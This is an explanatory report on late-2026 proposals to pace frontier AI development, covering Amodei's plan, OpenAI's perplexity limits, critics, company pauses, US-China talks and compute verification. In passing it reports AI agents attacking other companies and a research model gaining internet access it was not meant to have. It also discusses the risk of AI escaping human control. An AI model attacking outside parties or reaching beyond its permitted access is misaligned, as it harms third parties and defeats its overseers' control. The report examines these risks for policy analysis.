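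Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. Chinese models are about four to eight months behind, so American companies could give up their whole lead and still gain less than a year. The rest would have to come from lengthening the lead or from an agreement with Beijing. His speed limit could use up most of the lead, since two waits of 60 to 90 days add up to four to six months. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait and slower American progress would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat too.

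Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument incomplete. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to build drones, and one country may lead in software while another leads in robots. Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that advanced AI might escape human control and his assumption that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei treats loss of control and Chinese military dominance as alternative outcomes, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. It is harder to say what a lead of a few months is worth, and the case for limiting the slowdown depends on that.

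Others think the lead is too short for this plan to work. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. American companies would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

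### OpenAI's limits on ability

Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

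Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e<sup>−(average of ln p)</sup>

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. An auditor could measure perplexity in hours on text the developer has never seen, whereas testing whether a model can carry out a month-long research project takes far longer.

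Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on the measure, but objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. This is a serious problem because such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Companies would then stay within the limit while building the agents that caused this year's incidents.

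Perplexity is also an odd way to compare models with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than quite small models of the time, even though those models were not superhuman in general. Negotiators would need to work out separately how each level of perplexity relates to dangerous abilities.

Limits agreed among American companies would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. If proving that the safeguards work took longer than the American companies' lead over Chinese developers, a Chinese developer could pass those limits first.

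### Opponents of a slowdown

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the September call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown, according to Parekh. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the detailed November plan met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would burden smaller competitors.

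The president rejected the idea in September. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, supports him, arguing that China would benefit from an American slowdown. Amodei's limit on the length of the slowdown is meant to answer this objection, but it works only if American officials can measure the US lead accurately and notice quickly when it shrinks.

Some critics who favour regulation don't trust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. Fudan University in Shanghai published a similar analysis of Anthropic that contrasts AI companies' claims about safety with their commercial interests.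 A rule may still be good if the company proposing it would benefit, but that conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else write the details.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) notes that competitors who jointly agree to slow their products may break it, and that some people think the president could use it to block such an agreement. Congress could grant an exemption, and Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, but President Trump could veto it.

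Other critics want the most advanced AI development to stop. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco on 12 November to block such development, according to Claims Journal. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Even if they won completely, Chinese developers could continue. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that belief is wrong, slowing down only delays the disaster.

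### When companies did stop

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its leading models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

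These pauses contradict the strongest version of the race argument, that no company can stop unless its competitors do. OpenAI paused even though its closest competitors, American companies with similar models, had not promised to wait. Anthropic's six-week delay was also voluntary, and more deliberate because the company planned it in advance. But Anthropic had a lead it could give up, so the delay fits the condition in its February policy.

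But OpenAI's two pauses were short, about 25 days in total, or roughly a fifth of a four-month lead, and the first affected only part of its training. Both came after its agents had attacked other companies, when carrying on would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. The September incident happened less than three weeks after the August pause was due to end, so the first pause evidently hadn't fixed everything. Competition may well have influenced how long the company was willing to stop, but outsiders can't tell from the dates.

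### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Beijing rejected Amodei's September proposal within two days. Its Foreign Ministry called his warnings fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), and its Commerce Ministry saw "technological hegemony" in them. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also wanting to hold China back with chip controls. The plan does have both aims.

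President Trump nevertheless received President Xi later that month, and the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In 2024, President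 Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, published by the White House, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed commitments that cover safety teams and tests for dangerous behaviour. At an earlier summit in Seoul, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined Western companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep severe risks below a set threshold. These commitments, like most Western ones, have no enforcement mechanism. They also matter most before release, because a Chinese company that publishes its weights can't withdraw a model the way Anthropic did in June.

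Singer expects Beijing's attitude to change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the new talks to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would let both governments do the technical work before either is ready to accept a limit.

### Do chip controls help an agreement?

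China has less reason to agree to a slowdown that would keep it in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from this problem and concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that limits both countries. Chip controls are an obvious way to apply that pressure while China can't make enough chips of its own.

Export controls are useful for bargaining only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for something. Amodei wants to keep them whatever happens, which would leave American negotiators with little to offer. The H20 and H200 deals have shown Beijing that the controls are negotiable, but Washington has changed its policy so often that Beijing may doubt any concession would last.

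The distrust that the controls cause hasn't prevented all cooperation. The September agreement came while the main controls were in force, and the Shenzhen talks took place in the same month as the new rule on renting chips. But a hotline requires little of either government. Asking China to slow its best developers while the United States keeps five times as much compute is a far larger request, and Beijing would probably bring up the controls early in any negotiation. The controls could also help a pause last, since the formal models suggest that pauses last longer if the country that is behind has few chips to cheat with.

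### Counting chips to verify a slowdown

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a developer's intentions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how they might also find out what the chips are doing. Each chip regularly stores a short fingerprint of the weights that it is training. The developer gives inspectors a record of the training run, and they repeat small parts of it to see whether they get the same fingerprints. They also examine chips at random to look for runs that the developer didn't declare. If a secret run uses a share f of the chips, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

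1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

For a run on 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of finding it.

A total ban on large training runs needs similar checks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty in 2025 that would prohibit training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Countries would have to monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach the limit, so leaving smaller clusters uninspected would carry little risk. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

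Both schemes fail if a country has chips that the inspectors don't know about. The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese companies' compute differ by 3 million H100-equivalents, so the estimate is too imprecise to reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000. Such a cluster could match the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in about ten weeks. It would need around 150 megawatts, so satellite images could probably show the building, but not whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or running a shopping service.

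The export controls make AI chips harder to count in one respect, because smugglers hide them from both governments. A chip sold openly with a location check would be much easier to find. Even if all sales stopped, Huawei's output would still be secret unless China let inspectors into SMIC's plants. Beijing would presumably ask for the same access to American data centres, where most of the world's AI chips are.

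Leicht and Singer warn that the science of verification is still young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Automated research, the main worry of the July signatories, is especially hard to check. A company could obey a limit on training while using thousands of copies of an existing model to look for better methods, and an inspector who counted its chips could not distinguish this from ordinary use of the model.
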